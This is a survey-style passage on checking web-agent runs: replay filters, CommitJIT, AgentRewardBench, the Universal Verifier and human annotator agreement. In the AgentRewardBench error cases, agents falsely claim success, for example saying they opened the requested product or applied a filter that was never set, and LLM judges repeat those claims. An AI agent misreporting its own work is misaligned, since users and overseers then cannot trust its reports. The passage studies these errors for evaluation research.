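The formula assumes that each step fails independently. That assumption suits failures caused by a slow server, but a missing selector fails on every replay and for every trajectory that needs it. Suppose 100 trajectories have 22 steps each, and one broken control accounts for 1% of the 2,200 steps. If 22 trajectories use the control once each, the filter rejects all 22, close to the 20 that the formula predicts. If the control is a "next picture" arrow that two trajectories click eleven times each, the filter rejects only those two. For selector failures, T should therefore count the distinct elements a trajectory uses rather than its steps.

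The more serious error is that replay can reject every trajectory for a particular task. If failures were independent, it would remove about a fifth of the data from every part of the site. But if the selector for the "Cancel order" button breaks, replay rejects every cancellation and keeps the rest, so a model trained on the remaining data has no examples of cancelling an order. A benchmark built from the same trajectories wouldn't test cancellation either, so its score wouldn't reflect the gap. If the broken selector is for the cookie notice on the first page, replay may reject every trajectory from the site.

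This problem is smaller when a task can be completed in more than one way. Wu and colleagues generate several trajectories for each task with different search strategies, so if the search box is broken, a trajectory that scrolls to the shirt may still pass replay. This doesn't help when the broken step is "Place order", because there is usually no other way to complete the purchase.

Replay also rejects long valid trajectories more often than short ones. Suppose half of the valid trajectories have 7 steps and half have 50. If each step has an independent 1% chance of failing in replay, 93% of the short ones survive but only 61% of the long ones, and the long ones' share of the data falls from 50% to 39%. This weakens one of AutoWebWorld's selling points, that its trajectories are longer than those in other datasets.

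### CommitJIT: checking only the steps that change data

The compounding formula also applies to a model that judges every step and can stop the run. Abrich (2026), in *Screenshots Are Not State*, calculates that if such a model wrongly rejects 5% of good steps, a good 25-step run has a 72.3% chance of at least one false rejection. Abrich's system, CommitJIT, checks only commits, the steps that change stored data, such as submitting a form. Office workflows typically have 15 to 60 steps but only one to three commits. With K commits and a false rejection rate of α at each, the probability of rejecting a good run is 1 − (1 − α)^K, which is at most Kα. With a 5% false rejection rate and three commits, this is about 14%.

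Abrich argues that skipping the other steps does not reduce error detection, because if navigation leaves the stored data unchanged, any wrong data must have entered at a commit. This works only if the check at the commit catches the error. For example, mistakenly choosing size L stores nothing, so the check at "Place order" must catch the wrong size. A task that only asks for the price of a shirt has no commit to check.

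A test in which a model judged 120 recorded desktop runs from screenshots alone supports half of the argument. When the model checked every step, it rejected all 63 good runs. Checking only commits, with an adjustment for each application's appearance, reduced this to 11. But the model then accepted 42 of the 57 failed runs, a false acceptance rate of 74%.

A program can't reach a commit without performing the navigation before it. If the link to the checkout has a new selector, the replay stops there, even if nobody meant to check that step. CommitJIT therefore also repairs broken selectors. It lists the controls on the live page and matches the recorded target to one of them, which Abrich calls re-grounding. After the commit, it reads the saved values back, for example from the next screen or by reopening the record, and accepts the run only if they are correct.

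Abrich tested this on 60 workflows in four open-source applications: Gitea (code hosting), Vikunja (to-do lists), Memos (notes) and Mealie (recipes). For each application, Abrich recorded 15 workflows on an old version and replayed them after one real upgrade. A separate query to the application's programming interface established whether each workflow had actually succeeded. The table includes two systems without CommitJIT's checks: ASI, which turns past runs into reusable programs, and Stagehand, a browser-automation tool that uses a language model.

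| Method | Workflows completed | Failures reported as successes |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged Playwright script | 4 of 60 | 0 of 56 |
| ASI | 42 of 60 | 11 of 18 |
| CommitJIT, selectors only | 42 of 60 | 0 of 18 |
| Stagehand | 56 of 60 | 2 of 4 |
| CommitJIT with re-grounding | 56 of 60 | 0 of 4 |

With re-grounding, 93.3% of the workflows worked without human help. The other four had no one-to-one match between old and new controls, for instance because the new form had an extra required field. A cloud model rewrote those four scripts using a copy of the page in which symbols replaced the real data, and all 60 workflows then succeeded. Every workflow was therefore still possible after the upgrade, so all 56 failures of the unchanged scripts were false rejections.

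CommitJIT had no false acceptances, but this is weaker evidence that it avoids them than it appears. CommitJIT and Stagehand completed the same number of workflows and failed four each, and they differed in how they reported those failures. In one of Stagehand's false successes, Vikunja had silently removed date words from a task's title, which a check for missing buttons would not catch.

Abrich is also the founder and chief executive of the company that develops CommitJIT and sells services based on it. The paper's first version reported that ordinary agents often saved a record twice after a crash and that agents with CommitJIT never did. The second version retracts this result because the ordinary agents had received only the page's controls and links, without its text, so they often couldn't see the record they had already saved. When every agent received the text, none saved a duplicate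 in 32 runs. The retraction doesn't affect the upgrade test, but it shows that a weak baseline can make a system look much better by comparison. Playwright scripts with better selectors would probably have completed more than four workflows.

### What each remedy may let through

Any fix that makes replay more tolerant risks accepting runs that should fail. Stable test identifiers, such as `data-testid="add-to-cart"`, add the least risk. Developers attach them to elements for testing and usually leave them unchanged when they redesign the page. This makes a selector less likely to find the wrong element, although the replay still passes if the button keeps its identifier but now does something else. Only the site's owner can add these identifiers, and owners sometimes change them. Zhang and colleagues found changed `data-testid` attributes among the causes of repeated failure.

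Retries help when failures are random. If a valid 22-step trajectory has a 20% chance of rejection, accepting it if any of three independent attempts succeeds reduces that chance to 0.8%. Retries don't help with a missing selector. They also make unreliable trajectories more likely to pass. A trajectory that works on only a fifth of attempts has a 49% chance of passing at least once in three. Each attempt must start from a reset site, because otherwise a shirt added to the cart in the first attempt may still be there in the second.

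To help replay tolerate pop-ups, a developer can register a function in Playwright that removes a known pop-up whenever it appears. This is harmless if the function clicks "Close", but if it clicks "Accept", the replay may sign the user up for a newsletter and still pass.

Re-grounding rescues the most trajectories, and its mistakes are harder to notice. Kluge and Stocco tested an algorithm called Similo, which compares the old element T with every candidate C on the new page:

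score(T, C) = Σ wᵢ × similarity(Tᵢ, Cᵢ)

The sum runs over properties such as the tag, the visible text and the position, and wᵢ is the weight of property i. Similo picks the candidate with the highest score, so it always returns an element, even if the right one is gone. On the Zoom homepage, it picked "Sign Up Free" instead of "Join" because "Join" had changed from a link to a button.

Of the 2,012 elements whose basic selectors had broken, the original algorithm got 86 wrong and a version tuned on these homepages got 24 wrong. Those 24 errors are 0.23% of all 10,376 comparisons. At that rate, about 5% of 22-step trajectories would contain a click on the wrong element, but without repair nearly all would fail. Some of the wrong clicks would stop the replay later, and the rest would lead to false acceptances. Accuracy falls as pages age. For versions one to five years apart, the best variant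 found 87% of the elements with broken selectors.

Language models can repair more than selectors. Zhang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 the failed script, the error and a screenshot, and it repaired 81 of the 98 scripts that had broken again. However, they counted a repair as successful if any one of up to five suggestions got the script past the failed step. A replay filter using that rule would accept any click that let the script continue, even one on the wrong item.

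Checking the data after each commit would catch the white shirt if the check covers colour, but strict checks again reject valid trajectories. In 52 runs on healthcare administration tasks, CommitJIT accepted only one of the 29 failed runs, but it also accepted just 6 of the 23 successful ones and referred the other 17 to a person. A data pipeline without human reviewers would lose those 17, about three quarters of its good trajectories.

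### Frozen sites and live sites

A frozen synthetic site removes most of these causes, because its design and stock never change and every replay can start from the same state. If the site reads the computer's clock, the developer has to freeze that too, or dates will remain a problem. Random delays can still make a step fail, but a second attempt helps distinguish them from defects in the site, since a step that fails every time probably points to a defect.

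The filter wrongly rejects a valid trajectory if the "Place order" button exists under the wrong selector, but it is right to reject the trajectory if the coding agent never built the button, because nobody can complete the order on that site. In both cases, the developer owns the code and can repair the site instead of discarding the data. Grouping the rejected trajectories by the selector that failed would show which repairs matter most, since correcting `#place-order` alone could restore every purchase trajectory.

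On a live site, the developer can't make that correction, and the site may change again before the next replay. Replay is most useful within minutes or hours of the recording, and for tasks that don't place orders or send messages. After several months, a failed replay is very weak evidence against the agent, because most successful runs would also fail to replay.

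## AgentRewardBench: expert labels compared with fixed rules and LLM judges

A developer who cannot replay a run can still check what it left behind with a fixed rule, or give the record to an LLM judge. AgentRewardBench, published by Lù and colleagues in April 2025, compares both methods with human experts' verdicts on the same trajectories.

### The trajectories and their labels

The dataset contains 1,302 trajectories for 351 tasks from five benchmarks. WebArena runs its own copies of a shop, a forum, a map and other sites. VisualWebArena adds tasks that depend on images, such as buying the television with the widest frame. WorkArena and its harder successor WorkArena++ use ServiceNow, a platform for office workflows, and AssistantBench uses the open web. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.3. Llama 3.3 reads only text, so it was not run on VisualWebArena.

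Six experts labelled the trajectories for success, side effects and pointless repetition, and discussed ambiguous cases until they could settle on a label. To test consistency, a second annotator labelled runs from only one agent and benchmark, GPT-4o on WebArena, and agreed with the first on success in 89.3% of them. If both annotators marked about 42% of the runs as successful, the rate in the published labels, kappa would be about 0.78.

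### What the fixed rules test

Each benchmark has rules that its designers wrote for each task. WebArena's rules check the agent's answer, the final web address or the page itself. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a later benchmark that reuses these rules, describes the answer and page checks. Depending on the task, string matching requires the answer to be identical to a reference, contain it, or mean the same according to a language model. To check the page, a program reads chosen elements after the run and compares them with expected values. AssistantBench also compares the answer with a reference, while WorkArena's rules check ServiceNow's stored records.

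None of these rules repeats the agent's steps. In the shirt shop, a page program could open the order page and check for "blue" and "M", whether the agent found the shirt through the search box or a menu. Unlike a replay filter, the program tests the size and doesn't place the order again.

### Equally many errors, of opposite kinds

Experts marked 295 of the 1,106 trajectories in the test set as successful. The table compares the benchmarks' rules with a GPT-4o judge that read a text version of the final page. Lù and colleagues publish the precision and recall, and the other figures are calculated from those and the success rates.

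| | Benchmark rules | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|
| Runs accepted | 197 | 351 |
| Accepted runs that had succeeded | 165 | 245 |
| Precision | 83.8% | 69.8% |
| Recall | 55.9% | 83.1% |
| False rejection rate | 44.1% | 16.9% |
| False acceptance rate | 3.9% | 13.1% |
| Wrong verdicts in total | 162 | 156 |

The rules and the judge made almost the same number of mistakes, but the rules' mistakes were mostly rejecting good runs, while the judge's were mostly accepting bad ones. A developer who trains on accepted runs would get 165 good examples and 32 bad ones from the rules, or 245 good and 106 bad from the judge. The rules look better if more runs are easy to collect, although they don't reject runs at random.

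The totals also hide large differences between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Successful runs | Rules: precision | Rules: recall | Judge: precision | Judge: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 119 of 310 | 79.0% | 53.8% | 70.2% | 89.1% |
| VisualWebArena | 79 of 276 | 85.2% | 58.2% | 63.0% | 86.1% |
| WorkArena | 37 of 64 | 100% | 91.9% | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| WorkArena++ | 52 of 348 | 83.3% | 38.5% | 63.0% | 55.8% |
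| AssistantBench | 8 of 108 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 77.8% | 87.5% |

On WorkArena, where the rules check stored records, they accepted 34 runs, all of them successful, and missed three other successes. On WorkArena++, which uses the same platform, they missed 32 of 52 successes. Lù and colleagues don't explain the drop. WorkArena++ tasks combine several subtasks, so a rule has more to check and probably more ways to wrongly reject a successful run. AssistantBench had only eight successes, too few to draw a conclusion about its rules.

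Lù and colleagues tested twelve judges, all models from 2024 and early 2025, and none reached 70% precision. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) tested newer judges such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 292 of the same trajectories and measured 77% to 89% precision. However, these judges worked without screenshots and found only 35% to 65% of the successes.

### Why rules reject correct answers

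One WebArena task asks for the closest national park to the largest city in Maine. An agent correctly answered in a full sentence that the closest national park to Portland is Acadia National Park. The rule required exactly "Acadia National Park", so the run counted as a failure.

Requiring only that the answer contain those words would fix this case, but it would also accept an answer that lists Acadia among five parks. *Surfer 2* (2025), which describes a computer-use agent, reports that such rules accepted wrong answers. It replaced WebArena's string matching with a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges and corrected 71 faulty tasks, including one that gave the number of orders as 24 instead of 21. A better way of comparing answers doesn't help when the reference answer is wrong, because a correct count will still be marked as a failure.

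Rules that avoid text matching can also be too narrow. WebArena Verified, a revised version of WebArena, checks some tasks by looking for a particular request from the browser to the server. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) presents an agent, Baya, that can create a forum post without sending that request, so the check would reject the run even though the post exists. Such a rule has the same weakness as a replay filter, since it accepts only one way of doing the task.

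A separate audit supports the finding that WebArena's rules reject many good runs. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 93 AgentRewardBench trajectories that the rules had marked as failures. Two language models reviewed every run, and two groups of people reviewed all the disputed cases and some of the others. The audit found that the rules had wrongly rejected 5 of 23 WebArena runs (22%) and 3 of 23 VisualWebArena runs (13%). The expert labels in AgentRewardBench imply nearly the same shares, 24% and 15%. The audit found no wrong rejections among 24 WorkArena runs. On AssistantBench, it attributed 5 of 23 failures to the tasks themselves, for example because a search engine had stopped working or required a CAPTCHA.

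### Effects on scores and rankings

The rules underestimate agents' success rates, and the GPT-4o judge usually overestimates them. The table shows the success rates on WebArena.

| Agent | Experts | Rules | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% |

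The experts scored GPT-4o nine points above Qwen, but the rules put Qwen ahead. Under the rules, Claude's lead over Qwen also shrinks from 22 points to about one, which is a single task. Lù and colleagues present this as a weakness of rules, but their judge also ranks Qwen above GPT-4o on WebArena and WorkArena++, contrary to the experts on both. Across the five benchmarks combined, the judge ranks the four agents in the same order as the experts, while the rules still rank Qwen above GPT-4o.

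The rankings change because the errors differ from agent to agent. On WebArena, the rules put GPT-4o's success rate 16.7 points below the expert labels, but Qwen's only 3.8 points below. One possible reason is that exact matching penalises an agent that answers in full sentences more than one that gives just the name. Lù and colleagues don't report whether this explains the gap. The GPT-4o judge showed no sign of favouring its own model, since it overrated GPT-4o's runs by 7.7 points and Qwen's by 19.3.

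Fixed rules still fail some successful runs by newer agents. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) ran agents based on GPT-5.5 on 165 WebArena tasks in four configurations and had people review every run that the rules had failed. The reviewers found 9 to 14 further successes per configuration, so the rules had missed between 15.5% and 24.6% of all successes. This is well below the 46% that the rules missed on WebArena in AgentRewardBench, but the two studies used different selections of tasks, and the reviewers overturned a verdict only when the evidence clearly showed success.

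Even these smaller errors could mislead a developer. When Gan and colleagues raised the limit for one configuration from 15 steps to 25, its score by the rules fell from 49 tasks to 43, as if the extra steps had done harm. After human review, the totals were 58 with 15 steps and 57 with 25. The rules wrongly rejected some runs because the agent reached a valid result but ended the run in a way the rules did not accept.

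### How the judge accepts failed runs

The GPT-4o judge receives the instruction, the final page, and the address, action and stated reasoning for each step. The page comes as either a screenshot or an accessibility tree, a text outline of its elements. Lù and colleagues tested how much the page matters by removing it from the input of a GPT-4o mini judge. Without the page, the judge had 60.7% precision and 73.9% recall. Adding the screenshot raised precision to 64.5%, and adding the tree raised it to 61.5%. The verdict seems to rest largely on what the agent did and wrote, so the agent's mistakes can mislead the judge.

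Lù and colleagues describe four kinds of error and give a case for each. In the first, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second product in the first row and wrote that it was the one requested. The judge repeated this claim. A screenshot would have shown the grid, but the judge had no screenshots in this case.

A WorkArena++ user wanted a list filtered by a unique ID. After several failed attempts, the agent wrote that it had succeeded, although the list had no filter. Again, the judge repeated the agent's claim.

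In the cereal case, the agent left the box in the cart and told the user only that it had found the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The judge introduced the error by writing that the agent had "identified and purchased" the cereal.

In the last case, the user wanted the driving time from an animal shelter in Pittsburgh to Schenley Park. The agent brought up the right route, with the time on the screen, but then reported that the task was impossible. The judge noted that the time was visible and accepted the run, even though the agent never gave the user an answer.

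A replay filter would probably pass all four runs if the site and its selectors hadn't changed. An end-state check could catch all four, but each run needs its own condition.

| Failed run | Replay filter | End-state check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the wrong product | passes | The final address is the requested product's page |
| Never applied the filter | passes, unless a failed attempt raised an error | The list's active filter contains the ID |
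| Left the cereal in the cart | passes | An order for the cereal exists |
| Reported the task as impossible | passes | The agent's answer contains the travel time |

Checks on stored state can be very precise, but they would not be enough for the travel-time task because looking up a route stores nothing. The check has to use the agent's answer, which is difficult for the same reason as with the Acadia rule, because "8 min", "eight minutes" and a full sentence may all be correct.

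The judge was also little help in finding side effects, meaning actions the user had not requested. It flagged 91.7% of the runs in which the experts saw side effects, but only 7.7% of its flags were correct. These figures imply that it flagged more than three quarters of all runs, so discarding every flagged run would leave a developer with little data.

### The dispute over the labels

These error rates all assume that the experts' labels are correct. Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft later questioned some of those labels. One expert rechecked 30 runs that AgentRewardBench labelled successful and that the agent had ended within its step limit. Using the actions, the agent's reasoning and the screenshots, the expert judged 8 of them to be failures. In one, the task was to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent opened an item with a phone screenshot.

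The 27% that Rosset and colleagues call a false positive rate is the share of success labels that their expert disputed, so it is a different measure from the judges' false acceptance rates. The expert checked only 30 runs, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 44%. The recheck also used Microsoft's own definition of success, and it included no runs labelled as failures, so it could not find successes mislabelled as failures.

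Some disagreement between annotators is normal. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), pairs of annotators agreed on 88.4% of verdicts about phone-app runs, close to the 89.3% in AgentRewardBench. If the disagreements in AgentRewardBench's test went equally in both directions, the second annotator disputed about 13% of the first one's success labels. Microsoft's expert disputed twice that share, which may reflect stricter guidelines as well as mistakes in the original labels.

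The effect on the main results depends on where the doubtful labels are. If 27% of the success labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly, the rules' precision falls from 84% to about 61% and the judge's from 70% to about 51%, while recall stays the same. If the errors are all in runs that the rules rejected, many of those rejections were right, and the rules' recall rises from 56% to about 76%. The audit by Dong and colleagues found nearly as many wrong rejections as the original labels imply, which is evidence against the second possibility. With labels this uncertain, small gaps between judges, such as GPT-4o's 69.8% precision and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 68.8%, don't justify choosing one over the other.

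## The Universal Verifier: LLM judges compared with human annotators

Rosset and colleagues disputed AgentRewardBench's labels while building their own judge, the Universal Verifier. They published it in April 2026 with CUAVerifierBench, a set of 246 human-labelled agent runs, and compared the verifier with two older judges that many published benchmark scores depend on.

### The two older judges

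*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first of these judges along with its benchmark. GPT-4V receives the task, the agent's final answer and the last few screenshots, and judges whether the agent succeeded. On 300 tasks it agreed with human annotators 85.3% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. Researchers still use the method. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) ran it with GPT-4o and the last 15 screenshots, and found that three runs of the judge gave nearly identical scores. This doesn't show that the judge is accurate, since one that always accepted the agent's answer would be just as consistent.

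This judge reads the agent's answer, so a false claim there can lead to a wrong verdict. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress*, found that final answers often contained invented facts, so they excluded answers from the input to their own judge, WebJudge. WebJudge uses a model to list the task's key requirements, then to rate each screenshot's relevance from 1 to 5. A final model call gives a verdict based on the most relevant screenshots and all the actions. WebJudge agreed with human annotators on about 85% of runs. But if a user asks for the price of a shirt, it can check only that the price appeared on the screen, not that the agent reported it correctly.

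A judge that is wrong this often can't reliably separate two agents whose scores differ by a few points, so *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) recommends manual annotation until someone has validated an automatic judge more rigorously.

### How the Universal Verifier reaches a verdict

The Universal Verifier first writes a scoring rubric from the instruction alone. For the shirt order, the rubric might give points for finding a blue shirt, choosing size M and completing the purchase. In early versions, a single model call wrote the rubric and scored the run, and the model tended to write lenient criteria that the agent had already met.

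Other early rubrics included criteria that went beyond the user's request. One user asked for a concert listed on Eventbrite and songs by its performers on Spotify. The rubric also required ticket details, a link to the event and links to the songs, so the agent earned 5 of 9 points and failed. Without those three criteria, it earned 5 of 6 and passed. Rosset and colleagues estimate that better rubrics produced about half of the verifier's improvement in kappa.

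Some criteria apply only under a condition, and the score leaves them out if the condition isn't met:

process score = points earned on applicable criteria / points available on applicable criteria

For example, a user asked for the price of a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight, or to be told if there were no flights. There were flights, and the agent earned 2 of 2 points for the search, 7 of 7 for checking availability and 1 of 4 for the seat price. Its total was 10 out of 13, or 77%, just below the 80% pass mark. If there had been no flights, the seat price would not have counted, and the same work would have earned 9 out of 9.

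The verifier then rates every screenshot against every criterion and keeps the few highest-rated ones for each criterion, so it is less likely than WebJudge to drop the only screenshot that shows the shirt's size.

A model scores the agent against the rubric twice, first from the agent's actions and text alone, then with the selected screenshots. If the two conflict, the screenshots take precedence. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a standard score by 6.2%, but the screenshot showed 2.8%. The second scoring caught the error. The verifier is also designed not to deduct points twice for the same mistake. One agent, asked to find the net worth of the boy-band member with the longest surname, chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. It lost points for the choice but not for looking up Timberlake's net worth.

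The verifier checks for side effects in a separate pass, which caught an agent that had added a coolant sensor to the cart when the user had asked only to compare shipping options.

The last step gives an outcome verdict, separate from the process score, based on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. A typical run takes 65 model calls.

### Error rates on two test sets

Both parts of CUAVerifierBench contain runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft web agent. In one part, Microsoft's experts labelled 140 runs on WebTailBench. In the other, annotators hired through Browserbase labelled 106 runs on Online-Mind2Web, Xue and colleagues' benchmark of 300 tasks on live websites. The table shows the error rates for outcome verdicts, including a test in which the older judges used GPT-5.2, the same model the Universal Verifier uses.

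| Judge | Model | False acceptance, 140 runs | False rejection, 140 runs | False acceptance, 106 runs | False rejection, 106 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

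The Universal Verifier accepts far fewer failed runs than the older judges, but it still rejects almost a third of the successful ones. Some of these rejections were for trivial faults. During development, the verifier rejected a run because the agent said without evidence that most Coursera courses are free to audit. It also rejected booking runs where the agent correctly stopped before payment but didn't repeat the details to the user. A training set filtered this way could lose many of its booking examples.

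The 1% false acceptance rate is probably too low. The lead developer refined the verifier over 32 experiments, measuring each version against the labels on the same 140 runs. The experts who labeled those runs also followed the guidelines the verifier is based on, so part of the agreement reflects shared rules about what counts as success. The sample is also small. Judging from the published rates, only about 59 of the 140 runs had failed, so the result would be compatible with an actual false acceptance rate of 5%. The 106 runs avoid the problem of refining and measuring the verifier on the same data, but there is a different problem with how the annotators arrived at their labels.

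### What a stronger model changes

Using GPT-5.2 in the older judges reduced false acceptances but increased false rejections. Better reading of the evidence alone would have reduced both, which suggests that GPT-5.2 also requires more proof before it accepts a run. WebJudge's kappa on the 140 runs fell from 0.44 to 0.33.

The older designs often can't supply that proof. When a user asks for a price, WebJudge never shows the model the agent's answer, so a lenient model may accept the run as if the agent had reported the price on the screen, while a strict one may reject it. Such rejections would explain why WebJudge with GPT-5.2 has the highest false rejection rate in the table, though nobody has checked the individual verdicts.

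GPT-5.2 is also strict when it has all the evidence. Rosset and colleagues kept the Universal Verifier's rubrics fixed and changed only the model that scored the runs. GPT-4o falsely accepted 34% of the failed runs and falsely rejected 14% of the successful ones. GPT-5.2 falsely accepted none and falsely rejected 28%.

The Universal Verifier's advantage comes from both its design and its model, although Rosset and colleagues credit only the design. The design helps, because the Universal Verifier made fewer errors of both kinds on the 140 runs than other judges using the same model. With o4-mini, it falsely accepted 15% and falsely rejected 25%, compared with 22% and 33% for WebJudge. With GPT-4o, it falsely accepted 36% and falsely rejected 12%, compared with 45% and 24% for WebVoyager's judge. But 36% is far above the roughly 1% of failures it accepted with GPT-5.2, so that low rate depends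 on the model as well.

With GPT-5.1 as the scoring model, the verifier had 12% false acceptances, 14% false rejections and a kappa of 0.74, the highest of the seven models tested. GPT-5.2 suits a developer who wants clean training data, while GPT-5.1 would give a more accurate benchmark score. If an agent succeeds in 30% of its runs, the error rates in the table imply that the verifier would report a success rate of 21% with GPT-5.2 and 34% with GPT-5.1.

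### From error rates to precision

A developer who trains on accepted runs needs to know how many of them really succeeded. Let s be the share of all runs that succeed, r the false rejection rate and a the false acceptance rate. The verifier accepts a share s(1 − r) of all runs correctly and a share (1 − s)a by mistake, so

precision = s(1 − r) / (s(1 − r) + (1 − s)a)

With a success rate of s = 0.3 and WebJudge's rates on the 140 runs, WebJudge's precision is 0.201 / (0.201 + 0.154), or 57%. The Universal Verifier's is 0.204 / (0.204 + 0.007), or 97%. The two judges accept almost the same number of good runs, but WebJudge accepts 22 times as many bad ones. The table gives the precision of each judge, with its original model, for two success rates.

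| Judge | 140-run error rates, 30% succeed | 140-run error rates, 10% succeed | 106-run error rates, 30% succeed | 106-run error rates, 10% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | 42% | 16% | 39% | 14% |
| WebJudge | 57% | 25% | 49% | 20% |
| Universal Verifier | 97% | 88% | 79% | 49% |

If an agent succeeds in only 10% of its runs, and even the best judge in the comparison has a false acceptance rate of 8% instead of 1%, about half of the runs that judge accepts are failures.

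The judges' error rates also differ between agents and tasks. On the WebVoyager benchmark, the original judge gave Fara-7B a success rate of 74.6%, and the Universal Verifier gave it 37.9%. Correcting both scores for the error rates measured on the 106 runs gives similar results, 52% and 49%, but using the rates from the 140 runs gives 95% and 55%. For an agent based on GPT-5, the two judges reported 90.6% and 71.0%. Every correction raises these scores above 100%, so the error rates measured on Fara-7B's runs can't hold for GPT-5's runs on these tasks.

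### When annotators read the verifier's reasoning

The Browserbase annotators labelled each run twice, first without seeing the verifier's verdict and then after reading the verdict and its reasoning. They changed 34 outcome judgements (16.6%). In 31 of those cases they switched from success to failure, agreeing with the verifier, and they moved away from its verdict in only one.

The main results for the 106 runs use the labels as they stood after this second stage. The next table compares both stages, with counts calculated from the published rates. Its figures differ slightly from the main results because it uses one set of the verifier's verdicts, while the main results average three.

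| | Before reading the reasoning | After reading it |
|---|---|---|
| Runs labelled successful | 29 | 17 |
| Of these, the verifier accepted | 11 | 11 |
| Runs labelled failed | 77 | 89 |
| Of these, the verifier accepted | 4 | 4 |
| False rejection rate | 62% | 35% |
| False acceptance rate | 5% | 4% |
| Kappa between verifier and annotators | 0.39 | 0.63 |

The verifier's verdicts are the same in both columns. Its false rejection rate fell because 12 runs it had rejected were no longer labelled successful. The 35% rate is closer to the truth if the annotators were correcting their mistakes, and the 62% rate is closer if they were deferring to the verifier.

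Some of the changes were clearly corrections, as in two cases where the agent's mistake can be checked in the record. One annotator described a task to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The annotator had accepted the run because the agent set the right filters, but the verifier identified a cheaper car in the filtered results. In the other case, the agent found the neighbourhood maps the user wanted but never gave the user the list.

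Other changes look more like a shift to a new standard. The same annotator had accepted a run in which the agent listed the services at several UPS locations, because the services sounded normal for UPS. After reading the verifier's objection, the annotator noticed that no screenshot showed them. The run then failed for lack of evidence, though the list may still have been right.

The experiment can't measure how much the annotators deferred, because they never read a persuasive argument for a wrong verdict and no control group simply looked at the runs a second time. Giving some annotators an argument against the verifier's verdict would show how easily they change their minds. The later labels may be closer to the truth, but until someone runs such a test, they aren't independent evidence of the verifier's accuracy.

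This weakens the claim by Rosset and colleagues that their verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. They compare its kappa of 0.58 with a kappa of 0.53 to 0.57 between annotators, but the 0.58 uses the later labels. On the first labels, kappa was 0.57 between annotators and 0.39 between the verifier and the annotators. The verifier's precision on these runs was 73% under either set of labels, with 11 of the 15 runs it accepted having succeeded.

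The annotators were not very reliable either. Before reading the reasoning, two annotators agreed on 79.6% of the runs. If both were equally accurate and made mistakes independently, each was wrong about 12% of the time. Many of the errors they later described came at the end of an otherwise successful run, when the agent chose the wrong item or left something out of its answer.

### Agreement on smaller questions

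People agree more often when they judge small, well-defined steps. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split 305 desktop tasks into about nine sub-goals each. For every step of a run, trained annotators recorded which sub-goal the agent was working on, whether it was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. Kappa between annotators and independent reviewers was 0.94 for completion and 0.85 for feasibility. But annotators spent 5 to 20 hours on each task.

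A GPT-5.6 judge was nearly as accurate as people at determining whether the agent had completed a sub-goal (94.1% compared with 95.6%). It was much worse at judging feasibility, with a macro-F1, which weights rare and common labels equally, of 61.9 compared with 91.6 for people. Annotators marked 15.3% of the cases as infeasible, but the judge marked only 5.1%, and more reasoning generally made it worse at this. Such a judge could wrongly lower the process score of an agent that finds blue M sold out. Judging all 305 tasks with the strongest setting cost about $250, or $0.82 per task.

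Checkpoints prepared in advance also seem to help. In *WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), people reviewed the intermediate goals for each office task before any agent attempted it. On 100 tasks, the judge's final verdicts agreed with the consensus of two annotators at a kappa of 0.83. That is much higher than the Universal Verifier's 0.58 to 0.64, but the tasks, agents and annotators all differed, so the checkpoints may not be the main reason for the gap.

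The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a judge that applies the same idea to training data for a phone agent. The judge splits an instruction into sub-tasks, such as opening a shopping app, searching for an item, selecting it and adding it to the cart, and keeps a run only if the agent completed all of them. It agreed with human spot-checks on 94% of 320 runs. This is limited evidence of the judge's accuracy, because the report doesn't separate false acceptances from false rejections or give the share of runs that succeeded.

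### Whether elaborate judges are worth the effort

Judges may not need complicated designs. Wang, Gu and colleagues labelled 931 phone-app runs for their benchmark, MobileJudgeBench, and used it to test 30 judges, which combined six judging methods with five language models. Accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. The most accurate judge used a simple method that gives the model the actions and up to 48 evenly spaced screenshots and asks for a verdict in a single call.

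The researchers also tested a version of WebJudge adapted for phones. With GPT-5-mini, it was right on 87.6% of runs, compared with 90.8% for the simple judge using the same model, and it used 20 times as many tokens. The study didn't include the Universal Verifier, so this result doesn't refute the case for it. The phone runs were also short enough for the simple judge to receive every screenshot in all but 12 of them, so there was little to gain from selecting screenshots. Selection might matter more on runs with hundreds of steps.

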